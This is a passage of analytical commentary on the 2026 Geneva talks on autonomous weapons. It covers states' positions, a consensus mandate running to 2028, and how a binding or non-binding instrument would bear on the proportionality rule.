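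Singapore made the best argument for caution. It said a premature treaty would fall short of the "gold standard", because an agreement without the states most able to build these weapons would hardly be effective. That is a serious practical difficulty, but waiting also has a drawback, because armies are already adopting these weapons. Ireland argued that more than ten years of discussion had produced enough agreement to start negotiating.

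The United States asked for the GGE to continue for several more years, with more meetings each year and subgroups on particular legal or technical issues. It said the GGE had not had enough time to agree on a further explanation of how existing IHL rules apply to the use of these weapons. The disagreement over proportionality is part of that unfinished work. A subgroup of specialists would be well suited to working through cases such as the four radars, but it could stall in the same way as the GGE if it also had to decide by consensus.

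The conference ended after an all-night session on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. Russian objections defeated the attempt. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, a swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026), also names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries had supported.

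The parties instead agreed on a mandate to elaborate an instrument "by consensus". The work will continue until 2028, and the GGE is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called the outcome the lowest common denominator. The mandate does go further than the previous one, because it covers the instrument itself and not only its elements. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028, and under the consensus rule a single objection would block them.

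Whether an instrument is binding matters less for the basic proportionality rule than for the measures that support it, because every state already has a duty not to launch attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. A binding instrument could add duties that existing law does not spell out, such as a ban on letting a weapon change its own search area or a requirement for a new legal review after a software update. A non-binding instrument could describe the same measures in as much detail, and armies might follow them, but a government could drop them without violating the instrument.
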